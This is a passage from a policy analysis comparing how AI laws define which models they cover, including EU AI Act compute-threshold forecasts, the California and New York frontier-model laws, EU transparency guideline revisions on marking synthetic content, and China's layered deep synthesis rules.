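| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, which is projected to grow about fourfold a year. It assumes that developers will use 40% of that compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute.

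A fixed compute threshold catches more new models every year because the largest training run keeps growing. If each tenfold range of training compute per model gets ten times the total compute of the range below it, the two ranges contain about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. With the largest run at 10^27 FLOP, there are two such ranges above 10^25, or about 30 new models a year. At 10^28, there are three ranges and about 45 models.

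Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast does not give the number of models the law will cover. Some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and the rules may discourage others from releasing models above the line. Companies that modify existing models could raise the number.

No reliable current count is available to check the forecast against. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance website, reported in April that 12 notable models had crossed 10^25 FLOP. In May, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number at more than 30. Both credit Epoch AI, but the real number is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so they probably used different lists. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 30 models in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 would have meant almost 50 by May 2026. A count barely above 30 would be behind the forecast, but these second-hand figures are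 too rough to establish that.

### Who wants to move the EU threshold

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets providers contest it, so the experts presumably wanted an easier or quicker route. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025.

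The Commission can update the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Act requires an update only when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission judges when that is, although the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes updating the threshold as a statutory duty. Quinn Emanuel also wonders whether the Commission will keep FLOP as its main measure after DeepSeek reportedly built a strong model with limited access to computing power.

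In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was a lower priority. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a new number. The July amendments to the Act left 10^25 in place, so the number from 2023 still applied when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Those powers include restricting a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

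The uncertainty affects any developer planning a model between the current threshold and a possible new one. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027. If it prepares for the safety duties and the Commission then raises the threshold to 10^26, the preparation will have been legally unnecessary. If it doesn't prepare and the threshold stays, it will be in breach on the day of release. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models above it in 2028. This would help the companies France and Germany have in mind, but developers of some fairly capable models would no longer automatically have safety duties.

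American politicians and companies are now having a similar argument. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes, he said that smaller developers would struggle with costs that richer laboratories could easily absorb. This is plausible if compliance costs are mostly fixed, since they would take a larger share of a small company's budget. A revenue test would address that problem without raising the compute threshold.

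A legislature could also avoid repeated updates by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a stable 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecasts. If the largest run is now 10^27 FLOP, that threshold would be 10^26, the figure in California's and New York's frontier laws. But a developer's status would depend on its rivals' training runs. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be in scope until a competitor trained one with 2 × 10^27, and the regulator would need accurate compute figures from companies that mostly keep them secret.

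### Adding a test of capability

Lawmakers can also look at capability directly, as the EU allows when the Commission designates a model below 10^25 FLOP.

California's legislature tried to define the models it would regulate partly by capability. An early version of SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and smaller models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those on common benchmarks. A developer of a smaller model would have had to predict its test results before training it. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

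Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It also counts later fine-tuning, which closes one way of avoiding the law and means it can start to apply to a model long after release. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^24 in each quarterly update, the model crosses the threshold with the fifth update.

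California also has a process for updating its definitions. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change them. The legislature still has to pass any change, so developers get more warning than they would from an EU delegated act, but an outdated threshold may stay in force longer.

### Using compute only to choose which models to test

AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 because more training compute generally brings more capability, developers can estimate compute before training begins, and authorities can check it cheaply. They recommended using the thresholds only as a first filter to find models that deserve closer attention, and basing developers' obligations on other evidence, such as tests of the model. Matteo Pistillo, Heim and two colleagues made a similar case in 2025.

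An invented example shows why such a two-stage design can tolerate a low threshold. Suppose 150 models exceed the threshold, and full safety duties cost €5 million per model. Applying the duties to all of them costs €750 million. If a first evaluation costs €500,000 per model and shows that only 30 need the full duties, the total is €225 million, with €75 million for the evaluations and €150 million for the duties. The saving depends on the evaluation correctly identifying those 30 models.

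The AI Act reverses the order by imposing the full safety duties first and considering the provider's evidence against them afterwards. This gives developers more certainty, because they know their duties from the compute estimate. Under the two-stage design, they would have to finish and test a model before they could budget for its release.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were likely to fail. She thought the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, partly because smaller models were catching up with larger ones. She suggested thresholds that adjust to the models developers are training, and an index that combines several measures of risk. Cohere builds language models, so it has a commercial interest in such rules.

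Hooker's objection also applies to the two-stage design, because a dangerous model below the filter never gets tested. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how many such models there will be. Methods that add capability without much training compute, such as heavy use of compute at inference, make her worry more serious than it was in 2024. But an authority that dropped the filter would need another easy way to choose among hundreds of models. The EU can designate models below its threshold, which partly answers the objection, provided that the Commission learns about the right ones.

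### New York changes its test of size

New York's RAISE Act shows how much a law can change between passage and its first day in force. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it:

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
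| Test of a developer's size | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Spending on compute is an unstable measure because chips get cheaper. If a rented chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $111 million, which is above the bill's limit. If the rental price drops to $1.50, the same run costs about $83 million, which is below it. A developer that trained later could therefore produce an equally powerful model without becoming a large developer.

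Revenue does not have this problem, but it measures a company's ability to pay, not the danger of its model. The amendments changed the law before anyone had to comply with it, when changes cost developers least. Developers that had followed the June text had to redo their analysis, but none had to dismantle a compliance programme the law had already required.

California moved in the opposite direction when it removed the user minimum from its law on marking AI content. The difference makes some sense, because adding a hidden mark costs much less than running a safety programme for a frontier model.

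### From the draft guidelines to the final ones

A regulator can also move a line without touching the law by publishing a new interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, from May 2026, differ in many details from the final version that the European Commission adopted on 20 July. Besides the changes on translation and on colouring old photos, these lines moved:

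| Case | May draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring faces in a photo, or deleting its background | Mark | No mark |
| Making a grey sky blue | Mark | Mark only if it changes the meaning, intent and message |
| Adding an object to a photo | Mark | Mark only if it changes the meaning and substance |
| A private person posts a deepfake of the mayor to criticise local policy | Label | No label, because personal posts on social media are exempt |
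| An evidently creative deepfake advertisement whose main purpose is commercial | Ordinary label | Lighter disclosure possible |
| A game scene that AI generates live | No mark if players know and nobody records it | No mark only if marking is also technically unfeasible |
| The provider's own tool for detecting marks | Allowed if it works with other providers' tools | Allowed only until a common standard is available |

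Most of these changes reduce what companies and users have to do, but the last two are stricter. The draft also exempted "source code" without explaining the term, while the Commission's final text spells out what it covers. The basic rule is the same, but developers of programming tools have less to guess.

The largest change is for private users. The draft did not treat a deepfake that might affect public debate as purely personal, so an ordinary citizen could have had to label one that mocked a mayor. The Commission may have dropped this duty because it would have been hard to enforce against millions of people and open to challenge on free speech grounds.

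The Commission narrowed the deepfake test for businesses as well. In the draft, deployers had to consider whether children or other easily misled people might see the content "at some point". The final guidelines limit this to the audience a deployer can reasonably foresee, and add the exclusion for companies that only commission an advertisement.

Several contested readings did not change after the consultation. A realistic image of an invented person still counts as a deepfake, and the deployer's intention does not matter. Summaries must be marked, and the Article 50 duties apply to open-source systems.

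In its final guidelines, the Commission credits comments from stakeholders and input from member states, but does not say who asked for which change. The changes probably benefit translation services and photo apps, which avoid marking routine output, and advertisers, who get more room for creative work. These companies did not necessarily request the changes, since the Commission could have reached the same conclusions from its own reading of the exception for minor edits.

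The Commission also removed a passage from the draft stating that providers had to combine marking techniques because no single one met all the legal requirements. Companies that signed the Code of Practice gain little, because the Code still normally requires two layers of marking. A provider outside the Code now has a better argument for using one technique, if it can show that it meets the legal standard.

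The Commission can revise guidelines quickly, but they are less secure than an amendment to the Act. The final guidelines came out 13 days before the duties began, and a court could reject the Commission's reading. If a court decided that translations are synthetic content after all, a translation service that had followed the guidelines would have to start marking its output.

### China adds new rules to old ones

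Chinese regulators have kept their original definition of deep synthesis and added other rules. They adopted the deep synthesis provisions in November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and included a duty to source training data lawfully. The measures refer providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labeling images and video. For filing, they rely on a registration system from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what an app shows its users.

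The 2025 labelling measures also rely on the list in Article 17 of the 2022 provisions to determine which services need a visible label. A company with a voice-cloning app therefore has to consult the 2022 provisions for its duty to prompt users about consent, the 2023 measures for rules on its training data, and the 2025 measures and their technical standard for the form of the label.

This approach lets a regulator respond to a new technology without reopening settled questions. A company that had already classified its app under the deep synthesis list could use the same classification in 2025. The definitions do not match exactly, though. A program that sharpens old photographs counts as deep synthesis, but it is debatable whether it also "generates" content and so falls under the 2023 measures. Its developer has to answer that question separately, and a later rule may use a third definition.

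The EU took a similar step in 2026, when lawmakers added the ban on tools that make sexual images without consent and left the Act's definition of a deepfake unchanged. Companies that had spent months applying that definition to their advertisements did not have to start again, but developers of general image generators now have to check the same product against two definitions.
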